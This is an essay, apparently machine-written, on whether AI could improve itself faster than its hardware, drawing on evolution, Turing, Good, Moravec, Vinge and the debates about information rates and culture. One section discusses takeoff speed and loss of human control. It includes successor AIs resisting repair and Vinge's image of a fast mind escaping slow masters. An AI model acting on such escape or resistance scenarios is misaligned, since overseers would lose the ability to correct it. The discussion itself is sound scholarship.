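# Biological evolution as a model for AI self-improvement: can software outpace the hardware it runs on?

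## The comparison between evolution and self-improving AI

Human brains have changed little over the past few tens of thousands of years, but people can now do far more with them. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as a precedent. They reason that if people could get from stone tools to spacecraft without better brains, a computer program might also become far more capable on the machine it already runs on, and a capable enough program might then design a better machine. The comparison comes up in disputes about how fast AI will advance and whether people could keep control of it.

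The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, used a stone axe and a microprocessor chip to illustrate how cultural change can outpace biological evolution. He wrote that humans adapted biologically to the world of the axe, but that the world of the chip arrived through culture, "much too fast for our biology to have kept up".

"Changed little" is a relative claim, and fossils qualify it. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, pooled fourteen studies of fossil braincase volume and found that brains in the human lineage were still growing from about 700,000 until about 10,000 years ago. They have shrunk somewhat since then, according to measurements cited in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025). The claim is therefore clearest for the last ten thousand years, which include the rise of farming,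 writing and industry.

### Terms

*Hardware* is the physical machinery that computes. In an animal this is the brain, and in AI it is chips and the data centres that hold them. *Software* runs on hardware and can change without anyone rebuilding the hardware. A person's software is learned knowledge and skill. An AI system's software is its programs, its trained weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) and its training methods. The boundary is less sharp in a brain than in a computer, because learning physically alters the connections between nerve cells, but a person can still learn new skills without a new brain.

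Three processes change what living things can do. *Genetic evolution* is change in a population's inherited genes. Individuals vary, and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common. *Lifetime learning* is what one animal or person learns between birth and death. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people pass on and add to, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last.

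### How the comparison entered thinking about AI

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the comparison between evolution and self-improving machines to a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler remarked that machines were developing far faster than animals and plants, and suggested that people were creating their own successors. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author says he fears no existing machine but does fear "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different".

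Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a learning machine to a Cambridge discussion club. Its brain was a set of wheels joined by bands, and a band tightened whenever the two wheels it joined turned together, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. Marshall added that such a machine might build others like itself, with slight accidental variations, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest. The design combined lifetime learning with natural selection. As Taylor and Dorin note, the paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so few people could have taken the idea from him.

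Alan Turing (1950) brought the comparison to digital computers. To write a program equal to an adult mind, he reckoned, would take about sixty people fifty years at his own working speed. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Since the first attempt would probably fail, the experimenter would have to try one child program after another, and Turing matched the parts of this search to the parts of evolution:

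- the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material;
- changes to the child machine correspond to mutation;
- the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

Turing hoped the search would be quicker than evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure whether a change is an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. Mutations also come at random, whereas an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. Turing expected little trouble from hardware. The computer parts that resembled nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like an atomic pile in which each neutron sets off more than one other, so that an idea put into it would lead to a whole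 train of further ideas.

A year later, Turing wrote that once machines started thinking, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Most later writers start from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument does not draw on evolution. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, including better machines of its own kind, and those could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called *recursive self-improvement*. AI helps to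 build better AI, which then helps more with the next round.

Good's argument does not depend on whether the improvement comes from better circuits or better programs. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought it would have to do a very large number of things in parallel, even though a computer's pulses might come a million times faster than the brain's. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

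Moravec tied the explosion back to biology. He called what was coming a "genetic takeover", a term from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In this hypothesis, organic molecules began as useful attachments to the clay, became better than it at storing and copying information, and eventually no longer needed it. Moravec (1987) argued in *Human Culture*, a talk at an artificial life workshop in Los Alamos, that a second takeover was under way, with culture in the position that organic molecules once held. Richard Dawkins had suggested the same idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). In a passage collected in Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, Dawkins observed that culture evolves many orders of magnitude faster than DNA, and that computers would lead any new takeover.

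Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) described how culture, carried by machines, would gradually take over from genes. Human beings descend from organisms that their genes defined almost completely. People now also depend on a growing store of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Living people still have to maintain that store, but machines do more of the maintenance every year. Moravec wrote that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and the takeover will be complete. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) made the same point by distinguishing two kinds of human heredity, one carried by DNA and the other passed from mind to mind. A fully intelligent robot would mark the moment when the second, cultural kind could exist without the first.

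In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that robots that reason about as well as people would appear between 2030 and 2040, and would then design their own successors. He expected the timing to depend on hardware. Extrapolating from the retina, he estimated that matching a whole human brain would take ten trillion arithmetic operations per second, and he expected computers to keep improving a thousandfold every twenty years, as they had for most of the twentieth century.

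Both halves of the analogy have drawn objections. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry rejected the clay hypothesis, partly because nobody had convincingly shown that clay crystals pass on inherited variations. The physicist Paul Davies replied, in effect, that the principle of a takeover is sound whatever the first living material was. As for culture, the blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* reports a mathematical analysis of cultural transmission that casts doubt on whether culture can ever break free of genetic evolution.

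In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used evolution to explain why machine intelligence could speed up progress. Natural selection tests each variant in the world by whether it survives. Animals can adapt and invent, Vinge wrote, but often no faster than selection can work. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. He argued that a machine running such simulations at much higher speed would be as far from people as people are from other animals. He called the arrival of such machines the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

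Vinge did not think speed alone was enough. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to one human insight. He reserved the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better as well as faster.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares biological life and machines in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, excerpted in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* He defines life as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate, which is broad enough to include machines. He then classifies living things by where their hardware and software come from.

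| Stage | Hardware | Software | Arrival on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 (bacteria) | evolved | evolved | about 4 billion years ago |
| Life 2.0 (humans) | evolved | largely designed | about 100,000 years ago |
| Life 3.0 (future AI) | designed | designed | perhaps this century |

Many bacteria swim towards sugar by changing direction whenever there is less sugar than a couple of seconds ago. This rule evolved over many generations and is encoded in their DNA, along with the plan for the sensor and the propeller, so no bacterium has to learn it. Humans learn nearly all of what they know after birth, and their families, their teachers and eventually they themselves decide what they learn. This is why Tegmark calls human software designed. Learning lets humans adapt faster when circumstances change. A population of bacteria may need many generations to become resistant to an antibiotic,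 while a girl who learns that she is allergic to peanuts stops eating them at once. According to Tegmark, human DNA has not evolved dramatically in the past fifty thousand years, while the information in brains, books and computers has exploded.

### Three claims inside the comparison

The comparison usually arrives as one thought. Moravec, for instance, wrote of machines carrying on "their own construction and increasingly rapid self-improvement", as though the two came together. It contains at least three claims:

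1. A learner can improve faster than the process that built it.
2. Its gains can accumulate without new hardware.
3. It can then redesign its hardware faster than outside engineers do.

Mice learn quickly but accumulate little knowledge across generations. A mouse finds its way around a new house in far less time than natural selection would need to breed the route into its descendants. Mice have no language, however, and as Tegmark points out, most of what a mouse has learned disappears when it dies. He rates mice as Life 1.1.

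Human knowledge has kept growing while the brain has stayed much the same. Language let useful knowledge outlive the person who had it, and writing let people store more than anyone could remember. People have still not redesigned the brain. They can fit artificial teeth, knees and pacemakers, which Tegmark counts as minor upgrades that raise humans to Life 2.1, but nobody can acquire a brain a thousand times bigger. Books and computers are physical objects too, so whether humans made these gains "without new hardware" depends on whether hardware includes objects outside the brain.

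An AI could stop at the same point. It might keep finding better training methods for the chips it already has, while new chips arrived only as fast as human engineers and factories could produce them. Vinge himself wrote that if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, progress in computer hardware might level off, leaving the world with very powerful machines but no runaway self-improvement, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress.

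The claim about hardware is also a claim about relative speed, which Tegmark's classification leaves out. A system that designed its own chips would qualify as Life 3.0 even if it took twice as long as a human team. The human precedent doesn't offer this comparison either, because no outside engineers were improving the brain while culture grew, whereas a whole industry is already improving the chips AI runs on.

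### Why speed matters

*Takeoff* is researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Those who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control, often debate how long the takeoff would last, because a longer one would give people more time to notice and correct faults.

To repair a faulty AI system, people have to notice the fault, work out its cause, and fix it, and each step can take days or months. If a new version appears every few years, they have time to find its faults while it is still weak enough to retrain or switch off. But if the AI improves itself several times before people finish inspecting one version, a fault can pass to its successors before anyone understands it, and those successors may be able to resist repair. The danger is greater if an AI's abilities suddenly generalise widely but its alignment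 with human aims does not, a hypothesis known as the "sharp left turn".

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought docility unlikely and expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In a year, the masters would do only about as much thinking as the prisoner does in half a minute, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, disagreed and held that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge did allow that people had some choice before the runaway began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger and perhaps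 steer, but admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

In 1872, Butler's fictional author was already urging people to check the advance of machines "while we can still check it". The same novel also describes a danger that does not depend on how fast machines advance. Taylor and Dorin recount Butler's fear that machines would even out the differences between people's powers, so that natural selection would no longer do much to keep human bodies strong and the human race would degenerate.

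## How fast natural selection and learning gather information

People learn much faster than their genes change. To find out how much faster, researchers have measured both processes in *bits*. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one possibility out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because each answer halves the number of possibilities and ten halvings reduce 1,024 to one.

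### How selection puts information into a genome

An organism's genes carry information about its surroundings. Peck and Waxman (2025) point out in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that anyone who sees a cactus can guess that the place is fairly dry. The genes came to carry this information because plants that coped better with drought left more offspring there, which made their genes more common.

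Natural selection is slow because the only feedback from one generation to the next is which individuals reproduced, and how much. If a young animal starves, the gene pool holds no record of whether the cause was poor eyesight, poor digestion or bad luck. Turing's experimenter, who could trace a weakness to its cause, would have had much more information.

Selection supplies at most one bit of information per generation if each individual has two offspring, both exact copies of it, and only the better half of all the offspring survive to breed. Under these conditions, the share of the population carrying any combination of genes can at most double each generation, which happens when every carrier survives. A combination that one individual in 1,024 carries therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to everyone. That spread corresponds to ten bits of information, because 1,024 is 2^10.

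Selection can add information faster in species that have more offspring. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a formula he first published in 1995: if a mating pair has N offspring on average, selection can add no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. Four offspring per pair allow one bit and eight allow two. All parts of the body share this total, so Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

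Real rates may be far below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20% more offspring. The chance of all 40 bits arising together at random is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve gradually, say in ten steps of four bits, each worth 2% more offspring. About one individual in 16 has the first four bits right by chance. With a 2% advantage, their descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten steps therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time spent waiting for useful mutations.

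### Kimura's estimate

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated how much information natural selection has built up in animals. By his measure, a set of genes holds more information the less likely it is to arise by chance.

J. B. S. Haldane showed that replacing one gene variant with a better one takes the same number of deaths whether selection is strong or weak, because strong selection kills more individuals in each generation but finishes sooner. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura later realized that this number, known as Haldane's cost, is exactly the information gained.

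To calculate a rate, Kimura needed to know how much fitness a population loses during such replacements. He used a value of 0.199, on a logarithmic scale, which came from a theoretical principle rather than a count of deaths. Dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2 gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals had gained about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This assumes that evolution kept to the same standard rate throughout. The link between deaths and information also fails once organisms shuffle their genes through sex.

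Counting the DNA that selection now protects gives a similar figure. Peck and Waxman note that the human genome would fill about 700 megabytes, and that selection weeds out changes in at least 7% of it. That 7% is 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. But they call the method naive, and use a standard model of evolution to show how inaccurate it can be.

In the extreme version of the model, every position in the genome alters the effect of every other. A population that starts with a random genome of five million positions picks up only about 17 improvements before any further single change would reduce fitness. Selection now protects all five million positions, so the counting method gives ten million bits of information, even though nearly all of the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

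### How recombination raises the limit

The one-bit argument assumed that offspring are copies of a parent, which is not true in sexual species. The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that this makes an enormous difference. In his model, which Worden describes in order to criticize it, a genome is a string of G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives.

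At the start every position is good or bad at random, so the average individual has G/2 good positions, and individuals typically differ from that average by about half the square root of G. Keeping the better half raises the average by most of that amount. Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near copies of them, so further progress has to wait for new mutations. Sex gives each child a random mixture of its parents' genes, so the number of good positions spreads out again and selection can repeat the gain. Two useful variants from different families can also meet in one child, whereas in an asexual species one family would have to die out or acquire the other's mutation by chance.

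MacKay found that a species can gain up to about one bit of information per generation from mutation alone, and up to on the order of √G bits with recombination, where G is the size of the genome in bits. With recombination, a genome of 100 million bits, Worden's figure for humans, could gain up to about 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden calls it "absurd" to assume that good positions simply add up. A protein folds correctly only if its parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails. In such cases fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, so a single failure can reduce it to zero. He also objects that MacKay counts good positions in the genome without showing what they specify in the body. But Worden admits that his own 1995 proof was not rigorous.

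*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) finds a more general limit. It defines information by how much selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be under chance alone. The most information a population can gain per generation is proportional to its size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it. Gains can exceed the early limits by a factor of the population size, but only when selection on each gene is weak.

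Weak selection is efficient because even a slight advantage raises a new variant's chance of taking over, which in a population of 100 is already 1% by luck alone. Stronger selection raises that chance further, but much of the extra selection affects how the variant spreads rather than whether it finally takes over. Weak effects on many genes can add up to a lot of information. In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals maintained 88 bits across 1,000 genes, with less than a tenth of a bit in each.

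Worden's objection therefore holds for a protein that either folds or does not, but it is weaker for traits that depend on many genes of small effect. Such traits are common, according to genome studies. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 could in principle gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and selection that changed direction could have undone earlier gains.

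### What one person learns

In the excerpt in Scientific American, Tegmark writes that a person's DNA holds about a gigabyte of information, while synapses, the connections between nerve cells, hold roughly 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times more. He concludes that no baby could be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams, because DNA has no room for the information.

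The human genome has room for what a person knows about English, but natural selection would be too slow to store it there. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an average adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, from its sounds to its grammar. Most of that is the meanings of words. A 700-megabyte genome could hold this amount more than 400 times over. But at one bit per generation, selection would need more than 300 million years to accumulate it, and English would not stay the same for that long.

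Storage capacity is also a poor measure of knowledge because it doesn't show how much has been learned. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, estimates of the number of synapses in the brain range from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The brain is highly redundant, and nobody knows how many of its synapses contribute to memory.

### Ten thousand generations against one childhood

At 25 years per generation, 10,000 human generations take 250,000 years. The total information that selection could add in that time varies widely depending on which limit is used.

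| Estimate | Bits per generation | Bits in 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 2,900 |
| Better half survives, no recombination | at most 1 | at most 10,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues' hypothetical case | 600 | 6 million |
| MacKay's model, genome of 100 million bits | up to about 10,000 | up to about 100 million |

Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits work out to nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. At that rate, a child learning English would gain as much information in less than a week as selection gains in 250,000 years at one bit per generation. In MacKay's model, selection gains up to eight times as much information in 250,000 years as the child does in 18, but the child still gains more than a thousand times as much per year.

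The figure for the child is very uncertain. Language is only part of what people learn, so 12.5 million bits is too low for everything a person knows by age 18. Tegmark's 100 terabytes, or 800 trillion bits, is about 64 million times as much and almost certainly too high.

Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks such as typing and found that people typically work at about 10 bits per second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, this rate counts only choices that affect the result, such as which key to press but not how hard to press it. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would process nearly 4 billion bits in 18 years. However, people need not remember any of the information they process, so this total does not show how much they learn.

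Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the figure seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. Their objection appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Zheng and Meister themselves put the input from the senses at around a billion bits per second. This would fill Tegmark's 100 terabytes in about nine days, so people must discard nearly all of it.

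The low figure is enough to compare speed, since a child gains far more information per year from language alone than selection adds to the genome. But a bit of learning is not necessarily worth as much as a bit in the genome. The human brain grew rapidly for about two million years, or some 80,000 generations. If Worden's limit holds, selection added less than 80,000 bits (ten kilobytes) to the brain's design in that time, under 1% of what Mollica and Piantadosi attribute to one language. Worden concludes that the human brain has many more circuits than other primates' brains but very little new design. If he is right, those few kilobytes were enough to give our ancestors the ability to learn a language such as English.

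### How learning steers selection

Animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Learning can still affect which genes spread, as the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. If some animals are born with part of a useful ability and can learn the rest, they may leave more offspring than those born with none of it. Their genes then become more common, and later generations may be born with more of the ability. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*.

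Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a computer simulation. Each simulated organism had a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. One form of the gene made the connection, another left it out, and a third, written "?", installed a switch that the organism could set during its life.

Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks was useful. A network with 19 of its 20 connections right was worth no more than one with none right, so selection could not favor partial success. Organisms learned by trying random switch settings, and kept the right network if they found it.

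Suppose an organism is born with ten connections correctly fixed and ten switches. It has only 1,024 settings to try, so about a thousand attempts give it a better than even chance of success. With more connections correctly fixed, it would probably succeed sooner, but a single wrongly fixed connection makes success impossible. The number of correct genes now affects how well an organism does, so selection can favour organisms that are close to the correct settings.

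Evolution without learning never solved the problem. With learning, the population found the good network after testing far fewer than a million organisms, and correct genes spread. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism, and a trial takes much less time and far fewer resources.

Learning also helped the population keep a solution once it had found one. Recombination does harm in this problem because an organism with all 20 genes right will probably not pass on the full combination when it mates with one that differs. Without learning, such an organism would have fewer than one equally good offspring on average, so the solution would die out even if it arose many times. Learning raised that average above one because offspring could learn the missing settings.

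The simulation stays within the limits on selection. Without learning, almost every organism does equally badly, so survival does not indicate better genes, and the population gains far less than one bit per generation. Learning brings the rate closer to the limit, but it can also weaken selection. Once only a few switches were left to learn, organisms found the right settings so quickly that being born with them gave little advantage, and selection hardly favoured replacing the last "?" genes.

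Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. They said the effect matters only where evolution would struggle without learning, and should be of little interest to biologists who think most problems have a gradual path to a solution. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* also objects that the organisms searched at random, which is "not learning per se". Hinton and Nowlan had expected a smarter search method to strengthen their case, because in most real tasks a learner gets some hint of whether it is improving.

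Cooperation may also be able to do this. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes learning as giving value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until complete, and uses a similar simulation to extend the argument to cooperation.

### What a faster learner gains

The speed of learning supports the first claim in the comparison with AI, that a learner can improve faster than the process that built it. The second claim, that the learner's gains accumulate, requires more than fast learning.

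Suppose every animal in a species learns 1,000 bits of useful skill by adulthood and passes none of it on. Adults in the first generation have those 1,000 bits plus whatever their genes provide. After ten thousand generations, selection may have added up to 10,000 bits to the species' genes, but each adult still learns only 1,000. If the animals learned twice as fast, adults in every generation would have 2,000 learned bits, but their total would grow no faster from one generation to the next.

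A species whose members don't pass on what they learn can still improve. Selection may make its members better learners, and the Baldwin effect may help useful genes to spread. Both changes depend on which animals reproduce, so they happen at the pace of genetic evolution. Ability can rise at the pace of learning only if each new learner starts with some of what earlier ones found out.

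## Why human abilities grew so fast on nearly unchanged brains

Humans are the only animals known to build on one another's discoveries on a large scale for many generations. They are also the only known case of minds whose abilities improved much faster than their hardware, so the comparison with AI depends heavily on why this happened. One explanation is that a fairly small number of genetic changes gave our ancestors much better brains. Another is that their brains were already good at learning, and culture let them keep what they learned.

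Chimpanzees learn techniques by watching each other, but their traditions stay simple, so differences between human and chimpanzee brains probably account for part of the gap in abilities. Human brains have grown no larger in the last ten thousand years, so cultural learning explains the growth in abilities over that period better than changes in the brain do.

### Better brains

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres. The brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans that walked upright, was only a little larger. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, had a brain of very roughly 900 cubic centimetres, and a living person's is about 1,350.

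In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this history to ask whether minds become exponentially harder to improve as they get better. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. The later step took about half as long as the earlier one, but it should have taken far longer if each improvement had needed ten times as much selection as the one before.

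This assumes that the two steps were about equally large, and the names scientists give to fossils do not establish that. Yudkowsky answered that brain size, stone tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate. He called this hand-waving, and he had a better argument based on energy.

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would then favour a smaller brain that did the old job with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so improvements in how the brain worked must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may install so much more of it that they spend more on lighting than before.

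Yudkowsky put the difference in brain size at a factor of four, but thought it explained less than half of the gain in ability. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He attributed most of the gain to better "algorithms", meaning the ways the brain processes information. These are inherited rather than learned, so they count as hardware.

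Yudkowsky also considered whether a thousand times as much selection on brains in the last 1.8 million years could have hidden the growing difficulty of each improvement. He agreed that selection had probably intensified, since the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. But he thought the mathematics of selection left little room for diminishing returns. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to a whole population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it does.

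A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and takes 875 generations to do so. If the advantage were a thousand times smaller, the chance would be 0.006% and the spread would take 875,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22 million years, several times as long as humans and chimpanzees have been separate. Improvements to the brain must therefore have continued to benefit the individuals who had them substantially. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for cases where everyone competes to mate with whoever seems cleverest. A tiny gain in ability can then bring a large gain in offspring, so reproductive success exaggerates how much the brain has improved.

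His remaining argument is that if brains had become steadily harder to improve, other animals should have had time to come close to us. Chimpanzees, for instance, might have reached simple strings of words while our ancestors were still developing grammar. By comparison, many species are poisonous, and none has poisons so much better than the rest that it has taken over. This argument is less convincing, because we did have close rivals. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago.

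The larger difficulty is deciding how much of human success to credit to the brain at all. Humans have achieved things chimpanzees have not, such as reaching the Moon, but they are also far more numerous and can tell each other what they know. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that any share of the achievement due to numbers or writing cannot also be credited to better brains. He thought the ability to accumulate knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case still better brains would not bring another gain as large. But he also noted that the printing press, which came long after humans had crossed any such threshold, seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing had.

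### A changed target

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that the jump from apes to humans was large but doubts that we can learn much from it about how intelligence improves. He argued in 2018 that selection in chimpanzees favours whatever helps them leave offspring, which is not mainly making tools, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at technology, but could have gone unused for millions of years because they did little for the animals that had them.

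Once circumstances changed and such abilities began to aid reproduction, selection could favor the neglected changes one after another. Progress would look steady throughout to someone who measured only reproductive success, but technology would show almost no change for millions of years and then a leap. Christiano added that selection does not favor skills because they will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge on, even if the group gains a lot.

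Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, named this the *changing selection pressures* argument and tried to test it by asking why other animals have no advanced culture. Parrots can pronounce words, for example, but no parrots in the wild have anything like a simple language. He considered three possible reasons and gave his rough confidence that each was the most important:

- selection did not directly favour cultural skills (45%);
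- such skills are of little use to animals whose other mental abilities are below the human level (40%);
- such skills are too complex for those animals to evolve (15%).

Only the explanation he rated at 45% supports Christiano. It is plausible because language needs a speaker and a listener, so a mutation that helps one animal to speak is worthless until others can understand. Listeners also have to trust speakers not to deceive them, and speakers need a reason to share what they know. Ngo could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of deliberate breeding. However, chimpanzees and other animals already help each other, often starting with relatives. Culture could have begun among relatives too, so it is odd that it never did if it would have been so valuable.

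The explanation he rated at 40% draws on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copy, and at 95% it comes at the twentieth. This modest gain in accuracy doubles how long a group can keep and improve a skill. Culture might therefore become useful quite abruptly in a species whose memory and social skills were improving slowly, with no change in what selection favoured.

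Christiano inferred that AI would not leap in the same way, because developers aim at useful abilities from the start. Ngo replied that people overlook simple and powerful ideas too. His example was neural networks, which AI researchers largely dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the networks' limits. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could make animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that developers will always pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems.

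Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about the past than this exchange suggests. Both think that selection on brains intensified, and Yudkowsky wrote that this could produce a huge gap between humans and chimpanzees even if each unit of selection brought only a constant return. But a change in what selection favored does not explain why so little new machinery was needed. Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, which Yudkowsky thought unsurprising. A mutation that is useful only alongside another cannot spread until the other is common, so complex new organs take a very long time to evolve. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, so selection could mostly just adjust existing brain structures. Those adjustments were enough for abilities as different as sewing and algebra.

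### Knowledge that outlives the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope explained the rapid growth of human abilities without assuming any sudden improvement in the brain. He began by distinguishing an *outer process*, a slow search that builds a learner, from the *inner process*, the learner's own learning. For humans, evolution is the outer process, and the learning a brain does in one lifetime is the inner process.

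Pope wrote that in most animal species, the members of a generation together take many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die. Humans use culture to preserve some of what they learn.

Pope estimated that if a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. So human abilities could rise suddenly even if brains had improved only gradually, once people no longer lost nearly all their knowledge when they died.

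The estimate counts steps, but a step of learning need not carry as much information as a generation of selection. After the same loss, one part in 10,000 of the 12.5 million bits that an English speaker learns about the language would remain, or 1,250 bits per person. That is far more than the one bit per generation that selection can add when offspring are copies of a parent, but less than MacKay's upper limit for sexual species. A large population would raise the cultural total, though not in proportion to its size, because most people learn the same things. Culture probably did accumulate information much faster than genes, but the factor of 100,000 depends on the assumption that the steps carry equal information.

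Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, objected that animals do benefit from their parents' experience. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers pass on hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams for their offspring. Because so many ways around the genetic bottleneck have evolved, Kulveit finds it surprising that a huge gain of this kind was still available. He points to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10% of the cells in two regions of the monkey cortex. He thinks they allow monkeys to copy a lot from their parents, yet monkeys have no civilisation.

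Pope replied that these channels are already full. A young animal gets whatever its parents can pass on, but this head start is the same size in every generation, so it raises the species' total information without making that total grow faster. Human culture can carry more in each generation than in the one before, so it does speed up the growth, and lifetime learning then determines the rate.

A culture's stock of knowledge stops growing when each generation loses as much as it adds. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things and learns half of what its parents knew. The stock levels off at 200 items, because each generation then loses 100 items and adds 100. If each generation learns 90% of what its parents knew, the stock levels off at 1,000, and at 99% it levels off at 10,000. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* makes the general point that when copying is inaccurate,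 each learner has to reinvent large parts of a skill, and the time and effort this takes limit how much knowledge a culture can hold.

Kulveit thinks animals could pass more knowledge through these channels than they do, but that for most of them it would not be worthwhile. On this view, something must have made knowledge more valuable for our ancestors to pass on. He suggests it was culture itself, which he regards as a second evolutionary search that runs on many brains at once and continues after they die. This search found fire, trade and language. Language may have let people pass on far more through the same channels, much as a modem sends more data than a voice call over the same telephone wires. Modern children absorb much more from their elders than young chimpanzees do, but this is weak evidence about how culture began, because thousands of generations of living with culture may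 have produced that ability.

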